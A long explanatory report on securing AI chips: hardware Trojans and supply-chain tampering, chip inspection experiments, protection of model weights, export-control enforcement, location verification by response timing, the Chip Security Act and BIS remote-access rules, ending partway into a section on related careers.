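A dishonest employee at the chip designer, or a hacker in its network, could hide a malicious circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, in the design files. Designers also buy finished circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies, and these blocks might have functions the seller has not disclosed. The fab receives the complete layout. One person there with access to the files could change a chip without help from colleagues, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). A packaging company could put the wrong die in a package.

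Tampering later in the supply chain usually takes less skill. An attacker can alter the firmware of a chip, board or server without changing its circuits. Boards also pass through warehouses and freight companies, where someone could replace a part or add one. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described American intelligence officers intercepting network equipment and altering it before delivery. Repairs create another opportunity, because a technician opens the machine and may install a part from a different source.

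For an AI developer, the worst result of tampering would probably be stolen model weights. An altered chip could expose the weights while processing them, or make its encryption keys easy to guess. It could also stop working when its owner needed it most, or introduce small errors into a training run that might pass for ordinary silent data corruption. If governments relied on attestation to enforce a treaty, a state could use altered chips to report less training than it had done.

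Counterfeit parts are a more ordinary problem. Some dealers sell used chips as new, relabel slow chips as fast ones, or sell dies that failed the factory's tests. These dealers usually want money rather than secrets, so the most likely harm is that a chip fails early. But a buyer who can't spot a relabelled chip would probably also miss a sabotaged one.

No hardware Trojan has been publicly confirmed in a commercial AI chip, and an attacker can usually achieve more with a stolen password or a bribed employee. But a software update can't remove a malicious circuit, so an attacker could use one for as long as the chip stayed in service.

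### Proofs and measurements

A simulation can try only some of the inputs a circuit might receive. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs a second would take around 10²² years. Formal verification engineers instead write a rule and use software that tries to prove it for every input. For example, a rule might say that no value from the key store may ever reach the debugging port. If the rule is false, the software can often produce an example that breaks it. Engineers can also prove that two versions of a design behave identically, such as the code they wrote and the network of logic gates that a tool made from it. A malicious change in behaviour between the two would make the proof fail.

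A proof covers only the rules that someone thought to write. The software can also run out of time or memory on a large block, so engineers often use it only on small, critical parts such as the root of trust. Blocks bought from other companies are harder to check because sellers may encrypt the code to protect trade secrets. A buyer can ask for an independent review, or surround the block with circuits that restrict which data it can reach. These measures don't show whether the fab made the chip that the design file describes.

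Test engineers check finished chips electrically, mainly for manufacturing faults. They may find a Trojan that disrupts the chip's normal operation, but they will probably miss one that stays dormant until it receives a particular signal. If that signal were a 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Other testers measure side channels, which are physical effects such as power use, timing and radio emissions that reveal something about what a chip is doing. An extra circuit draws a little power even when dormant. A circuit drawing a thousandth of a watt in a 700-watt chip would add only one part in 700,000 to its power use, while ordinary chips of the same model can differ by several per cent. Testers therefore measure one small region at a time and average many readings. They also need a chip they know is clean for comparison. If the fab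 altered every chip, they would have to compare their readings with a simulation, which is less exact.

### An experiment with four chips

Engineers can also photograph a chip's circuits and compare the images with the design layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes.

The researchers had the original design files but couldn't alter the finished chips, so one group, the red team, altered the files instead. The silicon then differed from the file in ten places on each chip, as it would if a fab had inserted a Trojan. According to the results table, four of the ten differences were extra cells and six were replaced cells. A cell is a small group of transistors that performs one operation, such as giving the opposite of its input. The 40 changes across all the chips affected about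 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

The blue team did not know where the changes were. It removed silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, then photographed the lowest layer of circuits with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design file and cut out each cell. Vias, which are tiny vertical connections, show up as bright dots in the pictures, so the software found extra cells by looking for these dots where the file had only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the file.

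| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Extra cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours to take the pictures | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, where it found only half of the replaced cells. The software also raised 517 false alarms, about 13 for every real change, and dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28-nanometre chip, one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The university suggests working in a clean room with a microscope made for photographing chips. A person can check a few hundred alarms by eye, so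 the method is still usable at this scale, though the checking takes time.

The bigger weakness of the test is that the red team chose its changes at random. A real attacker would look for a replacement that resembles the original. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same pictures to find out how many such lookalikes there were. They combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove dirt and noise, then gave every pair of types with the same width but different functions a score:

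similarity = vias that line up ÷ all vias in both cells

One pair, for example, had 16 vias in total, and 12 of them lined up, so it scored 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns match completely.

With this approach, they found all the original changes, including the three the blue team had missed, and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. In most of the closest matches, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Sharper pictures of the same kind might not tell such cells apart. Microscope techniques that show how the fab chemically treated the silicon might, but using them across a whole die would be expensive.

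Chip designers can address this more easily by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and setting their design software not to use them. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on chip area or speed, so a physical design engineer could make later inspections much more reliable with a fairly small change.

### Would this work on an AI chip?

The method could help a government examine a few AI chips, but it is far too slow for routine checks. Puschner and colleagues photographed less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years for an 800-square-millimetre die, and fifty microscopes would need 25 days. AI chips would take longer because their features are much finer and require smaller pixels. Halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels. Some of the newest processes also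 put power wiring behind the transistors, where it blocks the view from the back. The experiment covered only the layer that contains the cells, so inspectors would need more pictures to check the wiring above it.

The number of false alarms would grow too. On an AI chip with a billion cells, the software would raise about 245,000 false alarms if it made mistakes as often as it did on the 28-nanometre chip. At a minute each, one person would need about two working years to check them.

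The inspection also destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues know of no way to photograph all the layers of an advanced chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. X-rays can reveal very fine detail, but so far only with a particle accelerator as the source. Inspectors can therefore examine only a sample and infer what the other chips contain.

Testing a sample of chips works well for detecting an altered photomask, because every die printed with that mask will have the change. It is likely to miss an attack that altered only a few chips. If 10 chips in a shipment of 100,000 contained a Trojan, inspectors who destroyed 100 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. Sampling may be good enough for a treaty on large training runs, where cheating would involve many chips, but it gives a developer little protection if a single altered chip could expose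 its model weights.

### Firmware, records and deliveries

Firmware is easier to check because engineers can test whether two copies are identical. Secure boot should stop a chip from running firmware that someone changed after the maker signed it. It can't detect malicious code that was added before signing or signed with a stolen key. In the SolarWinds attack, one of the examples in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), attackers added code to SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed the signed update.

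Firmware release engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key in a separate secure device and requiring two people to approve each release. They can also have two teams compile the same source code on separate computers. If the results match, an attacker could have inserted malicious code only by compromising both computers or hiding it in the source. A public list of every signed version makes it harder to secretly give one customer a special version.

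Supply-chain security staff keep records of the parts in each server, including where each part came from and who has handled it. They might notice a delivery that went missing for two days, a component from an unapproved dealer, or the same serial number in two places. The records won't reveal a change by someone with legitimate access, and the people who fill them in can falsify them.

When servers arrive, technicians can check the seals and serial numbers, compare the boards with photographs of a trusted example, and reinstall the firmware from a trusted copy. An X-ray may show a component added to a board, but it won't show a few extra transistors inside a die. Attestation should expose a counterfeit that lacks a genuine key, but a genuine chip with a Trojan might still pass because it has its key. After a repair, technicians need to repeat these checks on the new part and erase any data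 stored in the old one before it leaves the building.

Thorough checks take a lot of time. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. At an hour per server, six people would need about a year to inspect them all. A buyer may prefer to check every server quickly and examine only a sample closely.

### What RAND asks of hardware suppliers

RAND's report sets out five security levels for protecting model weights, from SL1 to SL5, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

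| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for hardware and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Use modern computers with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Review the security of every new supplier |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use suppliers about as secure as the developer itself |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Audit the code in hardware; use confidential computing |
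| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Buy only from an extremely reliable source or build in-house; formally verify key components |

The SL5 supplier rule would be particularly hard to meet because even Google, which designs its own AI chips, depends on outside companies to make them. Developers would have to decide whether firms such as TSMC and SK Hynix were reliable enough, and what evidence to ask for.

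Hardware can also slow a theft after a hacker has broken in. At SL4, RAND recommends a physical limit on how quickly data can leave the system that stores the weights. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, giving the security team time to notice. Ordinary text answers need far less capacity. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

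The experts also disagreed about the top two levels as a whole. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on work that developers must start years in advance, including hardware procurement. The American think tank IFP has proposed a national programme to reach SL5 and lists hardware security first among the needs.

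*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is an informal guess, as the talk said that this was not publicly stated anywhere. If it is right, most developers still have to finish ordinary supplier checks before the search for hidden circuits becomes their most urgent problem.

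### Why a rival state can't simply trust the maker

China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location-verification features could act as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. Nvidia denies this, according to TRT World. The regulator's questions are not evidence that a backdoor exists, and Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to build one, since the discovery of a backdoor could ruin its foreign sales.

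But a denial can't settle the matter for a Chinese buyer. Nvidia has to obey American law, and spies might alter its products without its knowledge. To rule out a backdoor, Chinese engineers would need the complete design, the firmware's source code, and proof that every delivered chip matched them. Nvidia is unlikely to hand over its design, and no method exists for obtaining that proof. Nvidia can let outsiders examine its location software, which it has described as optional and customer-installed, but examining the software would not reveal what is in the circuits.

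China's suspicion also has a precedent. During the Cold War, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to other governments. Americans have similar fears about Chinese hardware. RAND cites a CNN report that an FBI investigation found Huawei equipment could disrupt communications about America's nuclear weapons. American inspectors would therefore have as much reason to doubt an attestation from a Huawei chip as Chinese inspectors would to doubt one from an Nvidia chip.

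### What open designs and joint inspection could add

If a chip's design is public, each government can use its own engineers and software to look for flaws. The governments would still have to check that the fab had followed the design, but they could both compare sample chips against the published layout.

Inspection is much more practical for a small, simple chip than for an AI processor. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips made with much older processes. They suggest that states may have to design and build verification hardware together. A separate security chip, like the guarantee processor in the FlexHEG proposal, would suit this approach. It would probably be slower than one made with the latest process, but speed matters less for checking and signing than for training a model.

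If inspectors photographed a four-square-millimetre security chip as quickly as the 90-nanometre chip in the German experiment, each sample would take roughly 65 hours. Ten microscopes could photograph 100 samples in about a month. The inspectors would need extra time to check the wiring, and the designers would have to avoid lookalike cells.

The states would also need a fair way to choose the samples, such as mixing all the chips from a production run and letting each side pick some to destroy before installing the rest. Neither side could be sure of keeping an altered chip out of the other's sample. The chance of finding a single altered chip would still be small, so the system should not depend on every security chip being unaltered. It could accept a statement only if several chips confirmed it.

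Joint inspection of the AI chips themselves would be more powerful. Engineers from both sides could follow a chip from its design files to the finished package, and build the verification circuits into a leading processor. But Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist, because the inspectors might learn trade secrets valuable to competitors. Nobody has yet found a way to let inspectors check production at a leading fab without that risk.

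## Who finds out where AI chips go, and how?

A chip that passes every test for tampering can still end up with an owner who should not have it. Compliance staff at chip and server companies and officers at BIS try to prevent this, but they rely largely on documents from the buyer. Engineers could give them better evidence by timing how quickly a chip answers a signal, which shows roughly where it is, and by counting chips at data centres at short notice. No American law requires either, though Congress was close to passing one in early December 2026. Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, so in November BIS made a separate rule about renting.

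### How many chips go astray?

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the typical route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. By the time anyone asks questions, the shell company has disappeared. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, and others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

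Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are rough. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number at tens of thousands a year. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year at the same pace. Senator Elizabeth Warren's figure of nearly a million chips, from the transcript Hendrix published, refers to Nvidia's own sales to China, so it is not comparable.

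In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. In October 2026 the company called the known diversion "insignificant" next to the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. Whether that is fair depends on the comparison. A hundred thousand chips would be less than 1% of the world's stock in January 2026, which Epoch AI put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. But Chinese companies owned about 5% of that stock, or roughly 750,000, not counting smuggled chips. If the smuggled chips were about as powerful as H100s, a year's supply at the faster rate would have added around 13%.

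### Who does the looking?

Export-compliance engineers decide which rules apply to a product before anyone sells it. Under American rules, a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at 4,800. The engineer must also notice when a new software setting or a different package pushes a product over the limit.

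Other compliance staff study the buyer. Suppose a two-year-old company with no customers orders 4,000 chips for a building with enough electricity for 500. An engineer who knows how much power a server draws can see that most of the chips must be going somewhere else, which a salesperson might miss.

Fleet-telemetry developers write the software that reports on chips after delivery. Data centres already collect temperatures, error counts and power use to find failing machines. The developers add each chip's identity and evidence of its location to this data, then write rules for raising an alarm. The hard part is deciding which alarms matter, because a chip may stop reporting due to a loose cable as well as smuggling to China.

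Auditors visit data centres to compare the machines with the sales records. Investigators start from a suspicion and search company registers, shipping documents, bank transfers and advertisements for second-hand servers. They need to prove who knew what, so they also read messages and interview employees. In a letter, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton calls export enforcement "a notoriously challenging problem" and cites the arrest of Super Micro employees over alleged sales of servers to China.

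BIS licensing officers, some of them engineers, decide whether a particular buyer may have a particular chip. Its special agents investigate suspected crimes, and its officers stationed abroad check that goods are where the exporter said they would be. David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its work against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Five months earlier, Transformer had described BIS's resources as extremely constrained. There seems to be no recent public count of BIS employees who work on AI chips.

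If American chips were at 500 foreign sites, and two officers visited each site twice a year for three days per visit, including travel, inspections would take 6,000 working days a year. At 200 working days per officer, that would require 30 full-time officers. Their salaries would be small compared with the value of the chips, but finding that many people who understand both servers and export law would take time.

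### Timing a chip's answer

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares three methods that could show where a chip is without a visit. GPS is accurate to within metres, but its signals are weak inside data centres, and about $200 of equipment can fake them. A chip could instead report which mobile-phone masts or wifi routers are nearby, but it would probably need an antenna, and its owner could fake those signals too. The third method, which IAPS prefers, is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. This is much less precise but harder to fake.

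A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, asks the chip for a signed answer, as in attestation, and notes how long the round trip took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought some chips, and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 310 km away. If one of the chips replies to the server in 12 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,200 km from Singapore. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

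The time a chip spends signing its answer only lowers the maximum distance. If signing took 2 of the 12 milliseconds, the message travelled for only 10, so the chip is within 1,000 km. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer, because the message can't travel faster than light. Routing the message through a computer in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't help a smuggler in Shenzhen, since the signature still has to come from the chip in Shenzhen.

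A smuggler might try to beat the limit with a faster connection. Radio waves, and light in the newest hollow fibres, travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, a 12-millisecond response could come from at most 1,800 km away, which still rules out Shenzhen. A cautious regulator could use 300 in the formula.

The 12-millisecond answer means only that the chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore, so it could be in Malaysia, but also in Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City. To narrow the area, the regulator needs more landmarks. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur got an answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip would be within 200 km of that city, which rules out even Singapore. To catch smugglers, though, it is often enough to show that a chip is not in China.

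### What the timing can miss

A slow response proves very little about where a chip is, because internet traffic often takes an indirect route. A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur might take 40 milliseconds to respond if its messages went through another country first. The formula would then show only that the chip is within 4,000 km of the server, and both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are within that range. Landmark servers therefore have to be close to the data centres and well connected to them.

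The distance to the border matters too. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule China out only if the reply came back in little more than a millisecond. Even a data centre across the city from the server might reply too slowly to pass this test.

Regulators could try to learn more about a chip's location from slow answers by comparing them with normal internet speeds. IAPS warns that this would be easier to cheat, because a private fibre line avoids the usual delays and makes a distant chip seem close. IAPS also suggests watching for changes in response time. If a chip that has answered in 8 milliseconds for a year suddenly takes 35, someone may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider, so regulators should ask what changed.

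The most serious attack is stealing a chip's secret key. With the key, a smuggler could use an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the response times would match Kuala Lumpur. False firmware could have the same effect if it made the chip sign responses for another computer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* pointed out that an early draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify a chip's location if an attacker had broken into its protected area. Extracting a key from each of thousands of chips would be slow and expensive for most smugglers, though perhaps not for a state.

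A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. The regulator could tell from the missing response that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone, and a large fleet always has some chips that are broken or in storage. To stop smugglers from evading the check just by disconnecting chips, regulators would need a register of each chip's owner and expected location, and a rule about how long a chip can go without responding before someone has to explain why.

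None of this should cost much. IAPS estimates that a simple software system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The first estimate is probably for a smaller network. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 300 AI chips. A demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out, so a regulator might not have to build many of its own.

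### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Some companies already track their chips. Google tracks the location of its AI chips across its data centres for security, two sources told Reuters in 2025. In December of that year, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary service that shows customers how their chips are performing in different places. The investor news site Parameter reported that the service collects internet addresses and time stamps, and that Nvidia cannot use it to control a chip remotely.

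An internet address is weak evidence of location, since anyone can send traffic through a computer in another country. The software would have to combine the address with a signed and timed response from the chip to be useful against smugglers. The customer also has to install the software and leave it running.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software will verify which chips these companies have and where those chips are, for use in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery and to limit the types and quantities of chips it sells to foreign countries.

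Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. The new requirement will add many more, but it applies to established cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A shell company that plans to disappear after one order has no such reason to cooperate. The tool will probably be most useful for finding chips secretly removed from real data centres and for helping BIS identify customers that refuse to install it.

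### Counting the chips

An inspector at a data centre with 10,000 chips can look for missing ones by choosing a sample at random from the sales records and asking to see each chip in it. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for finding chips that someone has opened. Checking 60 chips gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing if 5% are missing, and checking about 300 gives the same chance if 1% are missing. The number of checks needed for that chance is roughly 3 divided by the share missing. It hardly depends on the size of the site, so 300 checks are about as informative for 100,000 chips as for 10,000.

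These figures apply only if the inspector picks each chip separately. Most servers hold eight chips, but checking all 64 chips in eight servers is less likely to reveal smuggling, because smugglers usually take whole servers. If 5% of the servers are missing, checking eight gives only a 34% chance of noticing, while 60 chips picked separately would lead the inspector to almost 60 different servers. The inspector must also pick from the seller's list, because the customer's may leave out the missing machines.

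A customer with many sites creates a similar problem. Suppose it has 20 data centres of equal size and one is empty, so 5% of its chips are missing. An inspector who visits three sites at random has only a 15% chance of visiting the empty one. The inspector should sample from all the customer's chips, or at least get a signed and timed answer from every site and visit those with the strangest results.

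For each chip in the sample, the inspector reads the serial number and has the chip sign a random number with its key, which is harder to copy than a label. This check would catch a customer who had replaced missing servers with borrowed ones, but not one who had brought the original servers back for the inspection.

Short notice makes it much harder to fool an inspector by moving chips. Five hundred chips fit in about 63 servers, which one or two lorries could carry. With a month's warning, a customer could fly them back from China, let the inspector count them and send them away again, but a few hours would be too short for that. If a customer has several sites, inspectors need to visit them on the same day, or the customer could show them the same servers at two sites.

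The Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that this wording is too weak and that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The Commerce Department could still require this when it writes the detailed rules. Foreign governments might object to American officials arriving unannounced, so the inspections might require an agreement with the host country or inspectors from that country.

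### The Megaspeed case

The case that led Nvidia to tighten its checks shows how long a suspicion can go unresolved. Megaspeed, the data-centre operator in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang testified on 3 December 2026 that he had learned "sometime in 2024" that governments were investigating the company. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sale list in June 2025. Huang said he did not recall when he found out.

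In November 2025, five months after Teter's decision, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. Warren asked him at the hearing whether that had been true. He answered that Nvidia, based on its investigations at the time, did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

Warren alleged in her opening statement that Megaspeed's chips were turning up illegally in data centres, including a project in Shanghai. She accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of them. She also repeated reports that the Commerce Department had silenced its investigators. According to Engadget, news emerged during the hearing that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have intervened. Infobae, citing the New York Times, says the department's investigation moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. Megaspeed says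 that it obeys export laws and will cooperate. None of the allegations about smuggling or interference has been proved in public.

Journalists and government investigators both try to trace where AI chips go. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

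Even if Nvidia did count every chip, the count would show only where the chips were that day. A weekly timed response from each chip would have given Nvidia, and later the government, a record of whether the chips stayed there. The case is also a reason to let compliance staff report problems to someone other than the chief executive. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board, but CBS News describes the chief security officer and a new vice president for national security risk as reporting directly to Huang.

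### What the Chip Security Act would require

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered another version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

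That version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that companies export. The mechanism could be:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another trusted organisation that it still has all the chips under secure control
- location checks by a landmark server, using software or firmware
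- anything else that the department thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could choose different mechanisms for different countries and companies. For example, Microsoft might only have to certify the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, while an unknown local company's chips might have to respond to a landmark server. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to chips, and it exempts chips in the United States. The department could also waive the requirements if they overburdened American companies facing foreign competition, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

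The deadlines are fairly long. The last column below shows when they would fall if the June version became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Draft rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules, with a mechanism required for exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
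| Stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman, who fears that dangerous AI may arrive before the later dates, wants campaigners to press the department to act early. An early start seems practical for location checks. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the checks could be ready in as little as six months. It also cites James Petrie's view that Nvidia's chips already contain the key the checks would need.

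The June version is weaker than the March version on reporting. The March version required the final rules to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under the June version, the rules "may include" that requirement. Without it, a company could notice that 500 chips had stopped responding and not report it. The department could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but would not have to. Rehman would make the register compulsory, partly because it could later help inspectors verify an international treaty.

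By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved its own version. Leaders then had to agree on a single text. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval for adding the chip measures, according to Eastland, but negotiators had not yet released the text and both chambers still had to vote on it.

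Besides the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, the package was due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over changes to export rules. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures are likely to become law if they stay in it. They could still be removed, as a similar measure was in 2025 after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones. In November 2026 the political mood was much less favourable to Nvidia than it had been then, and Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, called for "ironclad" legislation (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

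### Is chip tracking "potentially infeasible"?

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called chip tracking "untested" and "potentially infeasible", which is hard to reconcile with Foster's account of what Nvidia told him. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster also said he had not asked why the company wasn't already doing it voluntarily.

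Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and his unconfirmed account of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on the H100. Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign cloud companies is further evidence that tracking is possible.

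The association's claim that location checks are "untested" is stronger. The prototypes involved a few chips whose owners cooperated. Nobody has published a test on a large fleet in which some owners tried to cheat, or shown how many honest data centres would fail the check because of slow connections. Trade associations want proof at a global scale before the law takes effect, but as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies, companies can hardly provide it without deploying the system. A trial in one region could avoid this problem. For example, Nvidia could run location checks on all its chips in Malaysia for six months and pay a team of hackers to fake the location of some of them.

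The department could choose audits instead, though location checks may be cheaper. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September that location checks would cost the least of the listed options, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review.

### When the chip stays put but its user is in China

A Chinese developer doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. Before November 2026, export controls allowed Chinese companies to use advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres over the internet (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026), and all of those chips would pass a location check.

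The new BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers data centres anywhere in the world. Under its main test, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750.

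Capacity at linked data centres counts together toward the limit. Suppose three subsidiaries of one Chinese company each rent 300 H100s from linked sites in Thailand. Each is well below the limit, but together they have 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP. The cloud company therefore has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and add up the chips by owner. Software engineers will have to connect billing records, ownership records and the system that assigns chips to jobs, because many companies run these separately.

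The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. For example, a data centre in Brazil that has been serving local hospitals needs permission to start renting most of its chips to a Chinese developer. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. There is an exception for systems that recommend products or videos, but companies have to file with BIS to use it.

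Suppliers must keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and treat a refusal to provide it as a warning sign. For Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, American-owned companies can avoid the new licence requirement if monthly reports go to BIS. The reports list each chip model, the quantity, the destination, and the buyer and its parent company. BIS officers could use them to start a chip register, if they have enough staff and good enough software to compare thousands of entries with shipping records and location data.

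A Chinese developer could still get round the rule. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so the developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies and stay below it. That would give it 3,500 chips, though it would struggle to train one large model on them across ordinary internet connections. It could also rent through a front company whose Chinese owner does not appear in any register. An engineer at the cloud company might notice that supposedly unrelated customers log in from the same place or run the same unusual software, but only by monitoring customers more closely than many of them would like.

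## What skills do these jobs need, and how do people get into them?

Export rules and chip-tracking laws create work for people who understand chips, and most of those people learn their trade in ordinary industry jobs. TSMC and ASML hire new graduates and train them. Nvidia and OpenAI tend to ask for seven or eight years' experience when hiring engineers to design chip security, so someone who starts a degree in 2027 might not qualify until the late 2030s. Most jobs aimed directly at AI risk are at research institutes, government bodies and start-ups rather than chip companies. There are few of these jobs, and they also tend to go to experienced people.

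### What employers look for

In the table below, times marked "about" are rough estimates for a new graduate. The others come from the experience requirements in job advertisements from TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and OpenAI. A company may still hire someone who doesn't meet all the requirements.

| Role | Core knowledge | Usual degree | Time to competence | Typical employers | Route to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
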